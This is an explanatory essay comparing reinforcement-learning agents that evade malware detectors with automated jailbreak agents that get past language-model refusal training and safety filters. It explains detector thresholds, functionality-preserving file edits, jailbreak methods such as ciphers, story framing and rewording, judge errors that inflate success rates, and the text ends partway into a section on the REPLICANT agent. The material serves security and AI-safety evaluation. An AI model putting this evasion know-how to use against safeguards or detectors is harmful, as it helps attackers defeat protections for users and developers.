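# What learned malware evasion agents predict about learned jailbreak agents

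## Malware detectors, language model safeguards and the agents trained against them

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing data or locking a hospital's files until someone pays. Antivirus products use detectors, programs that examine a file and decide whether to let it through. Many detectors use machine learning, meaning they learn to tell harmful files from harmless ones by training on many examples of each. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now have similar safeguards. Their developers want them to answer nearly everything people ask but decline a small class of requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon.

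An attacker whose file or request fails can alter it and try again, and a program can automate this. *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2017) presented an evasion agent, a program that learns by trial and error which changes to a malicious file will get it past a detector. A jailbreak agent similarly learns which rewordings of a request will make a language model answer when it should refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this kind of learning among the main families of jailbreak methods. The malware work is several years older, and how useful it is for predicting what jailbreak agents will do depends on how closely the two problems match.

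### How a malware detector decides

The oldest kind of detector stores a signature for each known piece of malware, a short run of bytes unique to it, and blocks any file that contains one. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021), this method is fast and raises very few false alarms. It fails against malware that nobody has seen before, and much modern malware rewrites parts of itself so that the old signature no longer matches.

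A static detector examines more, still without running the file. It extracts properties such as the file's size, the entries in its header (the block at the start that tells the operating system how to load the program) and the system functions that the program names, and converts them into a long list of numbers called the feature vector. A model trained on labelled files then computes a score from those numbers. A static detector can stop a program before it has done anything, but it never observes what the program does. It detects only features that tend to go with harmful programs, and a harmful program can lose those features and remain harmful.

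A dynamic detector runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and records its behaviour. Disguising the file's bytes does little against this. But each run takes time and computing power, and some malware, as Aryal and colleagues point out, can detect a sandbox and stay inactive until it reaches a real machine. Most products therefore combine static and dynamic methods, and some also monitor programs continuously on the live machine. Most attacks published up to 2021 targeted only static detectors, so a high success rate in that literature does not mean the malware would have evaded a complete product.

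The operator picks a threshold, η, and the detector blocks every file whose score reaches it. The true positive rate is the share of malicious files that the detector blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it blocks. Lowering η raises both rates. Because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, even a detector with a small false positive rate can block more harmless files than malicious ones. On a network with a million harmless files and a hundred malicious ones, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% will block 90 malicious files and 10,000 harmless ones. Operators therefore tend to set the threshold high and accept that some malware will get through.

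Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, tested a plain static malware detector. They collected 3.2 million files and trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a model that adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees of yes-or-no questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught 94.48% of the malicious files that appeared in the twelve weeks after its training data ended, though they note that many uses need a false positive rate below 0.1%. They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files, had detected at first. The model ranked a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one about 0.3% of the time on ordinary test files and about 4.6% of the time with the evasive files.

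Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why malicious files can evade a detector. The first is drift, in which malware and ordinary software change over time until they no longer resemble the examples the detector learned from. The second is that the model may be wrong about some combinations of features, and better training can correct much of this error. The third is that some malicious and harmless files look alike in everything the detector measures. Training cannot separate these files, and a threshold set to avoid flagging harmless ones lets the malicious ones pass.

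### Refusal training and filters

A developer can build a safeguard into a language model or run one beside it. Refusal training builds it in, by training the model on harmful requests until it declines them. A refusal is one of the model's possible outputs, and no separate detector produces a score to compare with a threshold.

A filter is a classifier separate from the model. An input filter classifies the prompt before the model answers, while an output filter checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of these built at the AI company Anthropic. Both filters are language models trained on artificial examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it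 stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. In an automated test with jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, the model refused 14% of them without the filters and over 95% with them. Every prompt in the test was an attempt to defeat refusal training, so the 14% does not measure how well that training works in general. The filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

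Attackers then found disguises that neither filter could detect alone, because each read only the prompt or the answer, and the answer made sense only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. It works in two stages to save money. A classifier that needs very little compute screens every exchange using the language model's internal signals, and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which decides. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, some of which may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% was wrongly blocked. Filter builders are evidently under the same pressure as antivirus vendors to limit false alarms, and have reached a similar rate, below one in a thousand.

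### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

"Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user that aims to get round restrictions on its output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that the model will read while working for a user, who is often the victim. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) makes much the same distinction.

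Direct prompt injection is harder to distinguish from jailbreaking, because in both the user types the attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) separates them by the user's objective. In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the system's safety rules forbid in every context, such as help with a biological weapon. In a direct injection, the safety rules allow the objective but it conflicts with the operator's instructions, as when a customer extracts pricing rules that an internal auditor might properly see. *SoK* (2026), a study that classifies injection attacks, instead counts an attack as an injection only if there are trusted instructions for it to override, whatever its aim. On this test the two classes overlap, but neither contains the other. Someone who gets forbidden material out of a model that has no operator instructions has only jailbroken it, while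 making a shop's assistant recommend a competitor is only an injection.

A system that resists jailbreaks may still fall to injections, because refusal training does not cover tasks that are harmless in themselves. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that injection attackers use methods much like those of jailbreakers. An experiment on injection can therefore show a good deal about how well an attacking agent learns, but rather little about how well a model's refusals withstand jailbreaks.

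### The evasion agent of 2018

Reinforcement learning trains a program with rewards instead of worked examples. The agent that Anderson and colleagues published in January 2018 has all the standard parts and is simple enough to follow in full. They set evasion up as a game in which each round begins with a malicious Windows program that the detector flags, and the agent has to change the file until the detector no longer flags it.

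At each step, the agent observes the state, a set of 2,350 numbers that summarise the file, including header entries, section names and sizes, counts of readable text and the frequency of each byte value. It then takes an action, which is one edit from a fixed list called the action space. Every edit on the list is supposed to be functionality-preserving, meaning that the program still does what it did before. For example, the agent can add material that the program never uses, change labels or compress the file. It chooses only the type of edit; details such as the new label are random. After each edit, the detector checks the file, and the agent receives a reward of 10 if the file passes and 0 if it does not. The round ends when the file passes or after ten edits.

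The policy, written π(*a*|*s*), is the rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The difficulty is that an edit may be useful without earning anything at the time. Suppose a file passes on the third edit. The first two earned nothing, yet the third might have failed without them. The agent deals with this by estimating, for each state and edit, the expected value of a sum that includes later rewards:

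*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ were 0.9, the first edit in the example would be worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, although its immediate reward was zero. The agent chooses its next edit at random, giving higher probability to edits with higher estimated value, so it favours what has worked but still tries alternatives.

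Anderson and colleagues allowed 50,000 edits for training. They trained four agents, each on a different collection of malware. Only 1.2% to 4.9% of the edits produced a file that passed, so the agents were rarely rewarded. They limited each file to ten edits because longer sequences made it hard to tell which edit deserved the credit and encouraged the agent to keep repeating a single edit. Such repetition can fool the detector, but it leaves a pattern that a new signature would catch.

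The target was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees trained on 100,000 files. With the threshold at 0.9, it had a false positive rate of about 1% and a true positive rate of about 90%. A vendor who needed a false positive rate of 0.1% would have had to raise the threshold on the same model, which would have made evasion easier. For the final test, the researchers held back 200 files from each collection and counted only those that the detector had caught before any editing. The evasion rate, the share of these files that passed after editing, was between 10% and 24%, only one to three percentage points higher than the rate from choosing among the same edits at random.

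Two design choices matter for any comparison. The agent's summary of the file used the same features as the detector, which the researchers expected to inflate the results. The reward also did not depend on whether the program still worked. The researchers assumed the edits would not break it, but two of the ten altered files they ran failed.

A jailbreak agent goes through the same loop with a prompt in place of the file. Vassilev and colleagues describe an arrangement of three models, in which an attacker rewords the prompt, the target replies and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. The judge's verdict can then serve as the reward for training the attacker. Relying on a judge adds a source of error that the malware agent did not have, because its reward was the detector's own verdict. If the judge mistakes empty compliance for a real answer, the jailbreak agent will learn to elicit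 it.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much of the target they require the attacker to know. With full access the attacker has the model itself and can compute the gradient, which shows for every input number how a small change would affect the model's error. In the notation of Anderson and colleagues, the attacker moves from an input *x* to

*x*\* = *x* + σ(∇ₓ*J*(*x*)),

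where *J* is the error and σ turns the suggested change into a permissible one. For a photograph σ is easy, since almost any small change in the pixels leaves a photograph. For a program it is the whole problem, because there may be no working program with the features that the formula asks for. They cite an attack with full access that evaded a detector of Android malware in 50% to 84% of cases and never produced an actual file.

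An attacker without the model may still see its scores, and can then tell whether each edit helped. Anderson and colleagues trained one agent this way in the 2017 version of their work, giving it an extra reward for lowering the score. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the verdict, pass or block. The 2018 agent worked under that condition, though its well-chosen summary of the file helped it. As the researchers defined them, both settings allow the attacker unlimited queries to the detector.

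Papers use the names for these grades inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues call full access "white-box", put score-based and label-only attacks together under "black-box", and use "gray-box" for partial knowledge of the model or its data. The 2018 paper applies "white-box" to attacks in which the attacker sees only scores. It is therefore safer to classify attacks by what the attacker sees than to rely on these names.

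Attackers can have any of these levels of access to a language model. Anyone can have full access to a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced. A commercial service returns text, sometimes with word probabilities. From a filter that only blocks, an attacker learns no more than a label, but the text of a refusal or a partial answer usually reveals more.

### Matching the two problems

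| | Malware | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker submits | A malicious file | A harmful request |
| What the attacker may change | The file, by functionality-preserving edits | The wording, so long as the request stays the same |
| What stands in the way | A detector | Refusal training and filters |
| What else success requires | The program still works | The answer is useful |
| Usual measure | Evasion rate | Attack success rate: the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim |

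The fourth row is easy to neglect, and neglecting it inflates results in both fields. A file that gets past the detector but then crashes is useless to the attacker, and so is a model that complies but answers with nonsense. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss by applying two jailbreak methods, which break up the request and disguise the answer, to difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right, but only 32.3% under one method and 49% under the other. Jailbreaking can therefore make a model much less accurate, but the size of the loss depends on the method, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

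### What a prediction would have to look like

The table shows that the two problems have the same structure, but not that results carry over from one to the other. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers both, and Hyrum Anderson, first author of the 2018 paper, helped write it, but a shared vocabulary is no basis for prediction. The malware results can predict something about jailbreak agents only if they lead to a specific expectation that experiments on language models could contradict.

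The 2018 malware agent did only slightly better than random choice. If the same holds for jailbreaks, a trained agent should succeed only slightly more often than a random chooser given the same set of rewordings, the same target and the same number of attempts. A much higher success rate would show that this prediction was wrong. No result could refute the claim that "attackers will find a way round", because it sets no limit on how long they may take.

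The conditions in that statement matter. If the trained agent could use rewordings that the random chooser lacked, a wide margin might come from the larger action space rather than from learning. The count must also leave out requests that the model would have answered anyway, just as Anderson and colleagues left out files that the detector already missed. Many published comparisons will not meet every condition, and they are weaker evidence as a result.

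Research on malware evasion should help predict attacks on filters better than attacks on refusal training, if it helps predict either. Filters closely resemble malware detectors because both compute a score, compare it with a threshold and have to keep false alarms rare. Refusal training has no close counterpart in antivirus software, and language gives an attacker far more options than a file format does.

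## Edits that keep a program working and rewordings that keep a request intact

An agent can choose only from its action space, so that space limits what learning can achieve. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, points out that researchers often introduce new edits and a new way of choosing among them in the same paper, which leaves it unclear where any gain comes from.

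### The edits open to an evasion agent

A Windows program file contains a lot of data that isn't needed to run the program. Static detectors still measure much of this data, so the edits in the published action spaces can change what a detector measures without breaking the program.

Some edits change header fields and labels, such as the names of the file's sections (the blocks that hold its code and data) and any checksum, digital signature or leftover debugging records it carries. Windows will normally start an ordinary program whatever these contain. A detector may still use them, either through hand-written rules that look for a particular value or through a learned model that associates certain section names with malware. Changing the value breaks the match without changing the code.

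Other edits add content that the program never uses, often taken from harmless software, so the program runs as before. The additions change the file's size, number of sections and byte frequencies, and learned detectors rely heavily on such statistics. All the harmful code remains, but it makes up a smaller part of what the detector measures.

Repacking changes more of the file. A packer compresses the program and adds a small routine that restores it in memory when it starts, so the computer still runs the original code. Compression hides the byte patterns, the readable text and most of the names of system functions in the file on disk, which together make up most of what a static detector examines. Harmless software uses packers too, so a detector cannot simply block every packed file. In the 2018 experiments by Anderson and colleagues, packing was the most common successful edit in three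 of the four malware collections, for both the trained agent and the random baseline. Later toolkits can also replace instructions with others that have the same effect, which defeats signatures based on a particular sequence of code.

Attacks on Android detectors mostly transplant harmless code. A typical Android detector works from a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) cut self-contained pieces of code out of harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones. Each piece turns some features from "no" to "yes" and makes the malicious app look more like the harmless one. The malware keeps working because the attack only adds code. Removing a feature would be much riskier, since the malware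 may need it to work.

These action spaces vary widely in size. The 2018 Windows agent chose from about ten kinds of edit, while McFadden and colleagues gave their agent 3,143 code fragments for one widely used set of Android features and 4,804 for another.

### Four conditions on a realistic edit

Pierazzi and colleagues explain why attackers work with lists of edits. A function φ turns a program *z* into its feature vector *x*, so φ(*z*) = *x*. An attacker who knows the detector can calculate a change δ that would make *x* + δ look harmless, but nobody can run φ backwards to get a program with those features. Real edits also change features the attacker didn't mean to change, because a transplanted function brings along the code it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features, η. The edited program has the features *x* + δ + η, and η can make detection more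 or less likely.

An evasion agent avoids the backward step by starting from edits that produce real files and learning from the verdicts. Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions that such edits should meet:

- The edits must be available, meaning that the attacker can make them automatically.
- They must preserve meaning, so that the program does what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to settle for a set of tests that both versions must pass.
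- The result must be plausible. An analyst who opened the file should take it for ordinary software.
- It must survive preprocessing, the automatic cleaning that a defender may apply before the detector runs. If *A* is a cleaning step and *T*(*z*) is the edited program, then *A*(*T*(*z*)) = *T*(*z*), so cleaning changes nothing.

Earlier attacks often did not meet at least one of these conditions. One attack only added entries to an Android app's declarations. This cannot break the app, but a defender can find and remove permissions that the code never uses. Another attack made deeper changes to the code itself, and many of the resulting apps stopped working.

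Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that an attack on real programs can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the detector. Such a change guarantees a real attack only in special cases, such as images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently. Success rates measured on features alone therefore tend to overstate how often an attacker could succeed with real files.

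### How few edits are enough

Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, built an evasion agent that records which edits worked and with what content. To find out which edits mattered, their program takes a file that passes, removes each edit in turn, and checks whether the file still passes. It then tries to replace each remaining edit with a smaller one that disturbs fewer features. In most cases one or two edits were enough, and the rest only raised the risk of breaking the file. This fits the 2018 results, in which the edit that most often succeeded in each malware collection needed a median of one to four steps.

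The detectors had two weaknesses. Song and colleagues tested the static components of three commercial antivirus products on 1,000 malicious files. Changing a single byte was enough to evade detection for 33 files on one product, 32 on another and 3 on the third. A one-byte change is unlikely to make a program harmless, but it can break an exact match, such as a match on a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes whenever any byte does. The products also gave weight to the number of sections, and one of them to section names.

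Two learned detectors hardly responded to changes of a few bytes. But adding large amounts of harmless content shifted the byte statistics they relied on, and the agent evaded them in 74% and 98% of cases, compared with 32% to 48% for the commercial products. Song and colleagues suggest that antivirus vendors tolerate such easily changed features because they are fast to check and raise few false alarms, and because other parts of the product may catch the program when it runs.

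### Checking that the program still works

Anderson and colleagues chose edits that should be safe by construction, but two of their ten sampled files failed. After consulting the developers of their editing library, they attributed the failures to unusual files. Some programs use the file format in uncommon ways, so a change in one place requires corrections elsewhere that the toolkit does not make. Some malware deliberately breaks the format's rules. Windows can still run these files, but an editing tool that expects a well-formed file may write back one that no longer runs.

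A larger test found a failure rate much higher than two in ten. Song and colleagues took 50 malicious files, applied one edit at a time and compared each file's behaviour in a sandbox before and after. With the 2018 toolkit, 160 of the 253 edited files (63%) either stopped running or behaved differently. Song and colleagues then rewrote most of these edits with more safety checks, and failures fell to 8 of 225 (3.6%).

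Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, compared the same toolkits independently. They used 100 harmless Windows programs, because malware may change its behaviour when it detects a sandbox. They ran each program three times before the edit and three times after, and compared the system functions it called, the processes it started and the known patterns of behaviour it showed. A program counted as intact if enough of these records agreed to within 5%. The table shows the share of files that still worked after one edit, combining the counts from both tests for the seven edits that the two toolkits share.

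| Kind of edit | 2018 toolkit, malware | 2018 toolkit, harmless programs | MAB-Malware toolkit, malware | MAB-Malware toolkit, harmless programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields and labels | 23% | 73% | 98% | 97% |
| Added content | 47% | 37% | 95% | 91% |
| All seven edits | 37% | 57% | 96% | 95% |

In both tests, the 2018 toolkit broke a large share of files and the newer one broke few, but the results differed on which of the older edits did the damage. Changed headers and labels ruined many malicious files and far fewer harmless ones, possibly because malware often breaks the format's rules. That cannot explain why added content did more damage to the harmless programs. The two teams also used different criteria for "still works", so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between the toolkits.

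Breakage inflates evasion rates because a broken file counts as a success if the detector passes it. If a share *E* of the detected files pass after editing and a share *v* of those still work, the attacker's real success rate is *E* × *v*. The highest evasion rate in 2018 was 24%, which would fall to 19% if *v* were 0.8. But the sample is very small, and eight working files out of ten are compatible with a true *v* anywhere between about 0.44 and 0.97, which would put the real rate between 11% and 23%.

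The damage also accumulates over several edits. If each edit leaves 37% of files working and the failures are independent, two edits leave only 14%. Even if each edit leaves 96% working, ten edits leave about two thirds. Tests of single edits, such as those in the table, are therefore a poor guide to whether files still work after many edits.

A broken file may be more likely to evade detection than a working one. Song and colleagues found that careless edits could overwrite other parts of the file, and overwriting the harmful code would remove what the detector recognises. If the reward depends only on the detector's output, training will reinforce such edits. MAB-Malware guards against this by running each successful file in a sandbox and starting again if its behaviour has changed.

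Kozák and colleagues listed eleven papers on attacks against malware detectors and found that seven had not verified that the altered programs still worked. They counted the 2018 paper among the seven, even though it had checked ten files. In 2026, McFadden and colleagues again assumed that edits designed to keep a program working would do so. They calculated in advance how each code fragment would change an app's features, then ran their attacks on those features without building and running every altered app. Their assumption is safer than the one that failed in 2018, because transplanted code only adds to the app and the agent is not allowed to combine fragments that conflict.

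### Rewording a request

Some jailbreak agents have a menu of strategies as their action space, such as translating the request, placing it in a story, arguing for it or putting it into code. Other agents write free text, using a language model to rephrase the request after each refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jailbreak methods that cover both forms. A menu resembles the action space of a malware agent, but free text has no close counterpart there because the jailbreak agent can submit anything it can write.

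Most of the four conditions are easier to meet with language than with programs. A user can type anything, so availability hardly restricts the attack. Plausibility matters only if a person or filter checks for strange prompts, and surviving preprocessing matters only if the service cleans up or rephrases what users send.

Preserving a request's meaning is harder than preserving a program's behaviour. A researcher can run an altered program and compare its behaviour with the original's, but cannot run a request. A rewording may also ask for something different, or ask for the same thing in a form that the model handles badly. In either case, the model may comply without giving the attacker anything useful.

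### Automated judges

Researchers test thousands of replies, so they usually use an automated judge to decide whether an attack worked. In 2024 Souly, Lu and colleagues examined how well such judges did in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, in response to papers that reported success rates near 100%. Another paper had claimed that just translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues repeated that attack, most of the replies were vacuous or incoherent.

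In one study, five paid raters scored 1,361 replies from 0 (useless to the attacker) to 1 (fully harmful), and the researchers compared the median rating with the scores of nine automated judges. The simplest judge counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. On average, it scored replies 0.48 too high. Four judges that used a language model were 0.15 to 0.35 too high. OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for harmful content in general, was 0.16 too low.

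Souly and colleagues designed a judge that gives no credit for a refusal and otherwise scores how specific and how convincing the answer is:

score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse but is neither specific nor convincing scores zero. This judge's average bias was only 0.01, but it was less accurate on individual replies. Where people had seen at least some harm, its score differed from theirs by about 0.2 on average.

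Even with better judges, the measured success rate still depends on which judge is used. Nguyen and colleagues ran their eight methods against three small open models with 50 harmful requests. The average success rate was 68.3% when they counted successes by searching for refusal phrases, 20.0% when they used a trained classifier, and 26.8% when they used a language model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions.

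Translation into rare languages showed the widest gap, with a success rate of 96.0% under the phrase search and 2.7% under the language model. For one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 replies the researchers reviewed were just translations of the request back into English. The phrase search counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal, which explains the gap.

These judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier found no successes for a method that places the request in a science-fiction story, while the language model put the success rate at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues did not check either judge against human ratings, so we can't tell which was more accurate. In a separate experiment, they showed that style affects the ratings small models give when used as judges. Rewriting an answer in a fearful tone, while trying to keep its information the same, lowered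 the ratings by 0.4 to 2 points out of ten.

An attack that makes many attempts magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts a share *f* of useless replies, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* useless replies gets through is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*.

If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, the chance that it accepts at least one out of 100 is 63%. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, a hundred times each without any rewording. Every request succeeded at least once according to the phrase search. The language model used as a judge accepted an answer for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the replies informally, estimated about 42%. Llama 2 had evidently given some harmful answers, but half or more of the successes found by the phrase search were false.

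Malware research suggests that success rates will be inflated wherever nobody checks that the attacker got something useful, and the same is true of language models. The evidence for jailbreak agents is indirect, because neither study tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A trained agent should be more prone to the problem, because the judge's errors enter its reward. Something similar can happen without training. In one of Nguyen's eight attacks, the language model that judged the final replies had also guided the search for a successful prompt, so the search could favour whatever that judge accepted.

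### How good the answers are

Even a perfect judge of harmfulness would not show whether a jailbroken model answers as well as it could. Few researchers are competent to grade instructions for a weapon, and publishing the correct answers would be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, jailbroke the models and graded the answers.

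They also rewrote school mathematics problems to seem to be about bombs and other forbidden topics, which triggered a model's ordinary safety training. To make sure the odd wording was not itself the difficulty, they wrote a parallel set about unicorns and similar harmless oddities, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model could solve.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

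tax = (*normal accuracy* − *accuracy when jailbroken*) / *normal accuracy*

A model's accuracy when jailbroken counts only the questions it agreed to answer, so the tax measures the quality of its answers separately from its willingness to give them. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% when jailbroken has a tax of 50%.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight methods, mostly on Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. Methods with similar success rates reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers reduced it only a little, while having another language model rewrite the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. The best methods preserved almost all of the models' accuracy, so the safety training had not damaged their abilities and the loss came from the jailbreak.

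The method that largely preserves accuracy leaves the question as it is and adds material around it, much as the Android attacks keep malware working by only adding code. Methods that reword the question can drop a number or condition that the answer depends on. Souly and colleagues ranked one of these rewording methods among the most effective of the 37 they tested, probably because an ordinary person could find the answers to their requests online within an hour. A loosely worded request may still bring out such an answer, whereas a mathematics problem with a number missing has no right answer.

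More recent results show that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and graded their answers to harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

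Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher, which accounts for much of the difference. The weaker models often failed to decode the question and so never got to the problem itself, while the stronger ones could decode and answer it. Performance fell more on tasks that need several steps of reasoning than on recall of facts. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that required the least.

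An automated attack that leaves the question unaltered and searches for text to place beside it reduced accuracy even less, by about 2% for Opus 4.6. On one of the other models, Zhu and colleagues also found that the versions of this text that were best at evading Anthropic's filters did no more harm to the answers than the other versions did. This suggests that defenders can't count on stronger evasion to lower the quality of the answers this attack obtains.

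These figures may somewhat favour the attacker. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best result, which is reasonable if attackers are persistent but raises the average. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than real projects. In a preliminary test on a many-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% under a selection of the jailbreaks.

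Even so, the losses on science questions are smaller than in the earlier tests on Claude Opus 4, partly because attackers have found methods that reduce the model's performance less.

Part of this change comes from stronger models, and malware has no parallel for that part. Windows does not get better at running damaged programs, so attackers had to edit more carefully before most of their files would work. A stronger language model, however, is better at making sense of a mangled request, so an old jailbreak that still gets past the safeguards will yield better answers from a new model without any effort by the attacker. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe to release.

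## How much learning adds to random choice

An evasion rate depends on how good the permitted edits are and how well the agent chooses among them. Running the same attack with randomly chosen actions gives a baseline that separates the two. The baseline's success comes from the edits and the set-up, and only the trained agent's improvement over the baseline comes from learning.

A defender needs to know whether learning or random choice contributes more to an attack's success. If random edits are enough to evade a detector, an attacker needs no training, and the defender should make the detector less sensitive to those edits. If success depends on learning, the defender can also make learning harder, for instance by limiting the feedback an attacker gets.

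### The 2018 agent and its random baseline

On the 200 files that Anderson and colleagues held back from their general collection, the agent's evasion rate was 24% and the random chooser's was 23%. The rates were 12% and 9% on ransomware, 10% and 9% on the Virut virus family, and 19% and 18% on adware, which shows unwanted advertisements.

These gaps are too small to show that learning let the agent evade detection more often. Even on ransomware, three percentage points is at most six files out of 200, and chance alone could produce a gap of about six points in either direction in samples of that size. All four differences favour the agent, but when the collections are pooled, the evasion rates are roughly 16.3% for the agent and 14.8% for random choice, a difference that chance could still explain.

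The agent did tend to need fewer edits. Among files that evaded detection, its median was 4 edits on Virut, against 5.5 for the random chooser, and 1.5 against 2.5 on adware. Both had a median of 2 on the general collection. Song and colleagues later ran the same toolkit on 5,000 malicious files, with and without the trained agent. The evasion rates against two research detectors were again almost identical, so the 2018 result was not due to a small sample.

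### Treating edits as independent choices

Song and colleagues blamed the way the older agent learned. An agent that chooses each edit based on the previous ones has to learn about sequences, and ten kinds of edit over ten steps give ten billion possible sequences. But the order rarely matters. For example, removing a file's debugging records and then renaming a section produces the same file as doing them in the opposite order. One or two edits were also usually enough, so Song and colleagues decided that their agent, MAB-Malware, could evaluate each edit separately.

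They modelled the problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each machine is one edit together with its content, such as a particular piece of harmless data. The program keeps two counts for each machine, α and β, which both start at 1. It raises α when the edit was necessary for a success, and β when the edit failed or was unnecessary. It estimates the machine's success rate as α/(α + β).

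The program draws a random number for each machine and picks the machine with the highest draw. The draws are usually close to a machine's estimate if the program has tried it often, and widely scattered if it has not. If the program always picked the machine with the highest estimate, it would never collect data on the others. A machine with α = 9 and β = 3 has an estimate of 0.75, but if the only other machine is untried, the program will still pick the untried one a quarter of the time.

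Crediting only the necessary edits keeps these counts accurate. Suppose a file passes after five edits, but only one was needed. An agent that rewards all five will waste later attempts on the other four. MAB-Malware avoids this by removing the unneeded edits before it updates the counts. When an edit succeeds because of the content it added, MAB-Malware also saves that content as a new machine to reuse on other files, whereas the 2018 agent had to find good content by chance each time.

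Learning can add a lot to random choice, but only with some methods. Song and colleagues gave a random chooser the same edits as their agent, MAB-Malware, to check that its gains did not come from better edits. MAB-Malware evaded the two research detectors 74% and 98% of the time, far more often than random choice did. A tree search, which plans sequences of edits, hardly improved on random choice.

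The gain was much smaller on commercial products. MAB-Malware improved on random choice by 8% to 9% on two of the three antivirus products, and on the third it reached almost the same rate as random choice, but faster. The third product appeared to rely mainly on signatures, which many different small changes will break, so an agent has little to learn about which change to make. Song and colleagues suspect that the other two products relied more on machine learning, which would explain why reusing successful content helped there.

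### When random edits beat trained agents

In one test, random edits did better than trained agents against commercial antivirus. Kozák and colleagues trained agents to evade a research detector built from decision trees, allowing up to 50 edits per file. On 2,000 new files, their best agent evaded that detector 53.8% of the time, while an agent choosing at random from the same set of edits evaded it 36.9% of the time, so training added about 17 percentage points. They then submitted altered files to eight leading antivirus products through VirusTotal. The random agent's files evaded these products 11.65% of the time on average, compared with 2.31% for the trained agent's files and 2.61% for files made with MAB-Malware.

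The random chooser did better on all eight products. One product let through 34% of the files, but without it the random chooser's average evasion rate would still be about 8.4%. In two of the four collections in the 2018 experiment, random edits lowered the median number of antivirus products that flagged a file by more than the agent's edits did. In the other two, they lowered it by slightly less.

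No agent in the test had learned from a commercial product, so the result does not show that learning is useless against commercial antivirus. The agents had all trained on the research detector, which Kozák and colleagues concluded was a poor stand-in for the commercial products. The result does show that training on the wrong target can be worse than no training. The trained agent may have settled on a few edits that exploited the research detector's particular weaknesses, while the random chooser kept trying a wider variety, but Kozák and colleagues did not test this explanation.

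### The design of REPLICANT

In August 2026 McFadden and colleagues published the largest comparison so far, built around an Android evasion agent called REPLICANT. At each step the agent either submits the app to the detector or chooses a fragment of harmless code to add to it. The program rules out fragments that would change nothing or conflict with earlier ones.

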